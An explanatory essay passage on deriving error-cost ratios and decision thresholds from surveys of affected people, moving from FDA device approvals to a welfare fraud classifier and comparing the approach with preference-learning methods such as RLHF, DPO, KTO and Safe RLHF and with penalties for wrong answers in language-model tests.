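Surveys have influenced some decisions. *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a survey of 142 patients that helped a manufacturer get clearance for people to use its dialysis machine at home without a carer present. In another case, parents' preferences determined the main measure of success in a trial of ear tubes for children. Patients' answers did not set a significance level in either case, and the firm considers the FDA's record of relying on preferences limited.

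Regulators already relax the evidence they require when a disease is severe enough, but they don't state a cost ratio. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021, when patients had few alternatives, despite disputes about whether it worked. A published ratio would at least let people see how much weight the regulator gives each error, and object to it.

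The timing of the calculation matters too. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest running a conventional trial and using the patients' level afterwards to help interpret the result. This protects the trial if the regulator rejects the method, but it lets the company choose whether to mention the survey. Suppose a useless device would have had a 3% chance of doing as well as the one in the trial. That result fails at the conventional 2.5% level and passes at the patients' level of 3.2%, so the company has a reason to bring up the survey, while a company with a clear success does not. Chaudhuri and colleagues also suggest fixing all the decision rules before the trial, preferably with the regulator's guidance, which avoids this problem.

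### From a trial to a classifier

An AI system can use the same core calculation, which derives a cost ratio from people's values and a threshold from that ratio. In the welfare example, the system that predicts income is the closest match to the device studies, because in both cases the same person could suffer either error. The fraud system requires weighing harm to claimants against harm to taxpayers, and the device studies don't show how to do that.

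A fraud model has a clear advantage over the heart failure calculation, which depends on a 50% prior that nobody can check for a single new device. The model gives each claim its own probability, and the agency can compare thousands of these probabilities with what investigators later find. The agency can also correct the threshold as results come in, while a regulator makes one decision about a device and may not revisit it for years.

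Cautious patients can still refuse an implant if the threshold for approving it was too lax for them, but claimants can't refuse a suspension. An agency also can't let each claimant choose a threshold, because anyone committing fraud would choose 1. The answers of people who have been wrongly suspended are easier to interpret than those of the Parkinson's patients, though, because nobody chooses a wrongful suspension out of an unusual tolerance for risk.

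The FDA's rules for surveys would also suit a welfare agency. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026), people who answer a survey on their own should first take a tutorial and a comprehension quiz. Hogan Lovells quotes the guidance as rejecting extrapolation beyond the levels in a survey, so an agency that asked about two-month suspensions shouldn't use the answers to set a cost for six-month ones. The FDA can judge whether a survey submitted by a device company left out an important harm, but a welfare agency that writes its own survey and sets its own threshold would need an outsider to do this.

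## Comparison with preference learning in fine-tuning

Developers of chatbots already train their systems on people's judgments through preference learning. They show people two of a language model's outputs, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more outputs like the chosen one. If the welfare agency used a language model to assess claims and write to claimants, it could pay claimants to make such comparisons. The model would probably improve in many ways, but without a separate survey of error costs, the agency still wouldn't know how much worse one error is than another.

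### From choices to a training signal

Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response to a prompt (the user's question or instruction) a hidden score called a reward, r. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the logit formula from the discrete choice experiment, with rewards in place of utilities. If 75% of people prefer A to B, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. If 99% prefer A, the difference is about 4.6.

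Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two stages. The developer first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. For each comparison, training reduces

−ln σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the reward of the response the person chose, r_l is the reward of the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The reward model then scores the language model's new responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase

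average reward − β × D,

where D measures how far the language model has moved from its original version. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores wrongly. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model that does best on the RLHF objective already contains the rewards. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is

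r = β × ln(π / π_ref),

where π is the probability that the new model gives the response and π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it. The prompt's own term cancels out when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore put this expression into the loss above and train the language model directly on people's choices.

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in reward is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14. The loss for this comparison has then dropped from 0.69 to 0.63. It would drop by the same amount whether the rejected response misspelled a word or recommended a lethal dose.

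### Why a spelling slip can count as much as a lethal dose

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar pair of examples. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. If 99% of people choose the better response in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements a value of 4.6, because it infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. The model can also understate a difference. If people split 60 to 40 over a question that matters enormously to both sides, it estimates a difference of only 0.4.

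Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair of responses, so they don't even show directly how consistently people would choose between them. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but it can recover at most that consistency.

A discrete choice experiment also relies on consistency, but it can produce a cost ratio because respondents weigh one error against the other in each question, such as ten more wrongful suspensions against ninety fewer missed frauds. In ordinary preference learning, the people who make the comparisons (labellers) compare two responses to the same prompt, so they never weigh a spelling mistake in one conversation against a lethal dose in another.

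Whitfill and Slocum prove that a better algorithm can't close this gap. Their proof uses only two prompts and carries over easily to welfare claims. Suppose two language models differ only in their responses to two claims. Model A advises paying an honest claimant but misses a fraud, while model B catches the fraud but advises suspending the honest claimant. Anna considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed fraud, and Ben considers a missed fraud nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

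If a researcher asks about each claim separately, Anna and Ben both prefer model A's response on the honest claim and model B's on the fraudulent one. An algorithm that receives only these answers has to pick the same model for both, although Anna wants A and Ben wants B. Repeating the questions wouldn't help, because their answers would still match.

Whitfill and Slocum's proof supports a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that training needs cardinal feedback. Anna could show which model she wants through an ordinal choice between A and B as wholes. Metric elicitation relies on choices of this kind. Ordinary preference data include no questions about trading response quality on one prompt against quality on another.

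Training already trades worse results on some examples for better results on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 examples through a DPO run in which no one had specified which examples could get worse. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### Asking labellers what an improvement is worth

Their remedy is to ask for willingness to pay, here the most a labeller would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments. They reported that each one took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice, although nobody seems to have timed them. Whitfill and Slocum then changed the loss in DPO to

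(r_w − r_l − payment)²,

so that training tries to make the difference in reward equal to the stated payment.

In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge the models as wholes as well as comparing individual responses. The method based on payments favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the labeller was indifferent in 12 of them, and that the payments led to the preferred model in 32 of the other 36. Counting wins is therefore usually good enough, but payments are much better when the two conflict. (The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may exaggerate the advantage.)

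Full training gave mixed results. On new comparisons, a small language model trained on payments agreed with labellers 51.6% of the time and one trained with DPO 51.1%, both barely above chance. Weighting each comparison by its payment raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on payments did better than the DPO model where the preferred response was better in substance (47.2% against 44.8%), but worse where it was better in style (55.6% against 66.7%).

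One would expect this pattern if payments direct training towards what matters. But the size of the effect depends heavily on β, which was 0.1 in these results. At β = 0.01, the model trained on payments had a payment-weighted score of 75.6%, compared with 47.2% for the other model. At β = 0.25, the scores were 28.2% and 22.8%. The model trained on payments was ahead each time, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

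A welfare agency would have more basic doubts about what the payments measure. The labellers didn't actually pay, so hypothetical bias could affect their answers. They were undergraduates and freelancers whom the researchers had hired, and they were pricing better replies to other people's questions. In the paper's example of a high payment, the rejected response to a question about data structures was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. A high payment to avoid that response makes sense, but it doesn't show that labellers can price the loss of a family's income.

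Whitfill and Slocum also prefer to treat the values they are estimating as the developer's own, which they point out avoids the problem of combining different people's preferences. This simplification is reasonable for a company tuning its product, but the agency would be skipping the question of whose values should determine the costs. The technique could work with claimants as labellers, but nobody in these experiments compared errors that would affect them personally.

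### Methods with an asymmetry built in

Some training methods let the designer treat good and bad outputs unequally. One is KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) named after Kahneman and Tversky. It learns from single outputs marked as desirable or undesirable, such as replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so it doesn't need pairs of responses. Each kind of output has its own weight in the loss.

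Both weights in KTO are 1 by default, although loss aversion might suggest giving undesirable outputs more weight. When there are more examples of one kind than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total influence of the undesirable ones. They found this range by experiment, and suspect that it works because good outputs raise scores on most benchmarks more than bad outputs lower them. In one test, halving the weight on desirable outputs reduced the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5.

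Ethayarajh and colleagues add that weighting undesirable outputs more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language. But the engineer sets the weights, and benchmark scores give them a reason not to be cautious.

Even a weight that came from claimants would not be a cost ratio, because advice to suspend an honest claimant and advice to pay a fraudulent claim are both undesirable outputs and would get the same weight. The agency could instead weight individual examples, giving a weight of nine to each wrongful suspension and one to each missed fraud. But KTO's loss levels off, so an example the model gets badly wrong may have little effect on training even if its weight is high.

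Safe RLHF separates harm from helpfulness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model that scores unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Training then increases the average reward while trying to keep

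average cost + d ≤ 0,

where the developer chooses d. If the average cost is too high, the algorithm automatically increases the penalty for harm, and it relaxes the penalty when the model is safe enough.

Over three rounds, this reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' test prompts, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of judgments, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

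But separate questions don't show how much helpfulness people would give up to avoid a harm. In Safe RLHF, that trade-off results from the developer's choice of d. The cost model also doesn't measure how bad each harm is, because it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the costs depend on how consistently people rank responses. An insult and instructions for making a weapon could have similar costs if nearly everyone ranks both below a polite refusal.

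The limit on harm also applies to the average cost across responses. With d at zero, one response with a cost of 9 is acceptable if nine others each have a cost of −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even this limit.

Dai and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. They tested seven multiples, from 0.01 to 100, and all of them worked less well than the adjustable penalty. The agency also couldn't take such a multiple directly from its survey, because reward and cost each have an arbitrary scale. If a claimant says that a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the agency can't infer that one unit of the cost model's output should count as much as nine units of the reward model's.

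### Penalties for wrong answers

A more explicit kind of asymmetry is the penalty for a wrong answer in a test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can then only help. They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, and telling the model so in the prompt. The usual reasoning about thresholds then applies. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, it should answer only if

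p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

Whoever writes the test again chooses the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) said in an earlier version that the penalty should ideally reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. It considered "somewhat arbitrary or even random" thresholds good enough for comparing models, provided the prompt states them. That is fair for a general test, but a welfare agency has one application and a known group of affected people, so a survey is much more practical for the agency.

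Researchers have already begun to set such penalties for realistic uses. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4. It describes the resulting rule, to answer only when at least 80% confident, as "exactly the behavior we want". Users didn't set the penalty, and the companies that made the products didn't know about it.

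Claimants might not accept a single penalty for every wrong answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone they aren't eligible, they may never apply and lose months of income. If it wrongly tells them they are eligible, they waste an afternoon on a form. The agency could ask claimants how many correct answers they would give up to avoid one wrong answer of each kind. If they replied 19 for a wrong "not eligible" and 3 for a wrong "eligible", the chatbot should say "not eligible" only when it is at least 95% sure, and "eligible" only when it is at least 75% sure.

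### Do models follow the costs they are given?

The agency could try writing the costs into the prompt. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions and found that all four abstained more often as the stated penalty for errors rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may not respond to the stated threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, which suggests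 that the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold.

If an agency told a model that wrongful suspensions are nine times as bad as missed frauds and the model became more cautious, officials could easily mistake this for the model applying the ratio. They should also try ratios of two and thirty, and check that the decisions change accordingly.

Moon found that a threshold outside the model works more predictably. He had each model estimate the probability that its own answer was correct, adjusted the estimates to match actual accuracy, and gave the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The estimates need to be calibrated on questions similar to those the models will face. When Moon calibrated them on one set and used them on a harder set with a threshold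 of 75%, the models did worse than if they had always abstained.

Training can also teach a model to apply costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same two error costs and threshold formula as the fraud system. The researchers took 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. They first asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning costs. Then they asked the models to make a decision about the same case, given the costs of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. They varied the ratio between these costs from 10:1 to 1:10 and described each decision in eight ways, including as insurance and as a bet.

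Before training, when the models had to answer at once, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Changing the costs also shifted their probability estimates by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, even though the evidence was the same. In the fraud system, a shift of that size could raise an estimate from 80% to 96%, and a claimant whom a 90% threshold should have protected would lose their payments.

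Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. Both kinds of mistake became less common. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the type of description was familiar. The skill carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. Models trained to answer at once still got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when the type of description was new.

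The most useful result for an agency may be about missing information. The researchers removed one or both costs from the prompt and put irrelevant details in their place. Untrained models that had to answer immediately correctly identified which costs were present in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, one of the six models did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%. The researchers also built a system in which one model checks whether both costs are present and another makes the decision. This was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases fully correct.

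These scores measure whether a decision follows from the model's own probability and the stated costs. A model with very inaccurate probabilities could still score perfectly, so the agency would also have to compare the probabilities with real outcomes. But the study supports keeping the costs separate from the model's knowledge and supplying them when it makes a decision. The agency could then apply new survey results immediately, whereas changing costs that are implicit in preference data requires new labels and more training.

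For a yes/no decision with two known costs, the agency can compare the probability with the threshold in a line of code instead of using a language model, which might misinterpret the wording. The training that Yamin and colleagues describe is more useful when cases and consequences are written in varied text, such as a caseworker's notes.

### Who gives the feedback

The people who supply preference data are seldom the people affected by the system's errors. The crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study worked for a data company and earned about $7 to $9 an hour, around twice the local average or slightly more. The researchers checked a tenth of the crowdworkers' work against their own judgments. Whitfill and Slocum paid about $15 an hour and gave bonuses to labellers whose answers agreed with other people's. Such checks catch careless work, but they would also discourage claimants from reporting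 unusual experiences, which the agency needs to hear about.

Feedback from users has a different gap because it leaves out affected people who don't use the model. If a caseworker uses a language model to assess claims, the caseworker can press the thumbs-down button, but a claimant whose payments stop may not know that the model exists.

AI companies have sometimes asked the public directly how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic turned the results into written rules and trained a model on them. In August 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Over 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible responses to contentious prompts,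 and OpenAI changed some passages of the document where participants disagreed with it.

Both exercises consulted people other than the usual labellers, and both changed how a company intended its model to behave. Neither could supply an error cost. Votes show how many people support a principle, and rankings show which response they prefer, but a principle with 95% support may still be minor. The participants were also members of the public rather than people whom a particular system had harmed, and the companies decided how to use the answers.

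### What preference learning does better

A survey of error costs requires a list of errors. The fraud system has only two, but a letter to a claimant can go wrong in many ways. It can be accurate but incomprehensible, or clear but needlessly frightening, or it can answer a question the claimant didn't ask. No survey designer could describe all of these in advance and ask how bad each one is. A labeller who compares two complete letters can take all their faults into account, including ones nobody had thought of.

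Choosing between two letters is also easier than stating a ratio. Participants in the cancer trial said much the same about choosing between classifiers. Preference data can come from ordinary use, so a developer can collect far more of it than any survey could. Treating all comparisons alike is a sensible approximation for most of what a language model writes, because the errors do similar and modest harm, but it fails when a few errors do most of the damage.

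The table compares the two approaches on the requirements for a usable answer, with a last row for open-ended outputs.

| Requirement | Survey of affected people | Preference learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the cost ratio | Yes, if the questions trade one error against the other | No, because each comparison is between responses to a single prompt |
| Stable | Averages can be, but individual answers vary and wording can change the ratio | Labellers agreed with each other on 62% to 69% of judgments in the studies above, and large datasets average out some of the noise |
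| Reflects the people affected | Yes, if the agency can find and recruit them | Rarely, because most labellers are hired workers or users |
| Precise enough | Often, since a rough ratio is much better than none | Good for choosing the better response, but gives no ratio to set a threshold |
| Covers open-ended outputs | No, only the errors on the list | Yes, including faults that nobody anticipated |

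### Using both

The agency could use preference learning only for the writing and a survey for the decisions. It would fine-tune the language model on comparisons of letters and explanations, with claimants among the labellers. To decide whether to suspend a claim, it would have a model estimate the probability of fraud without seeing any costs, calibrate that estimate on its own past claims, and use ordinary code to apply the threshold from the survey. If the survey produced a range of thresholds, claims whose estimated probability fell within it would go to a caseworker. So would claims where the survey hadn't covered the action.

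The survey could improve the preference data for errors in the text itself, such as a letter that wrongly tells people they have no right to appeal. The agency could ask claimants how many confusing letters would be as bad as one letter with that mistake. If they said 50, the agency could give comparisons that involve the mistake 50 times the weight in training. The question compares the severity of different errors, which is the information the two-prompt proof shows is missing from preference data. The agency would need to ask it only about the few errors that might do serious harm. It would have to test the resulting model, though, because giving a few examples a very large weight can make a model worse at everything else.

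Preference data could improve the survey in return. If claimants keep rejecting letters that are accurate and polite, the agency should ask them why. They might explain that a phrase such as "under investigation" made them afraid to spend their remaining money. If the survey had described a suspension only as two months without payment, its designer could add that fear to the description and ask again how bad the error is.
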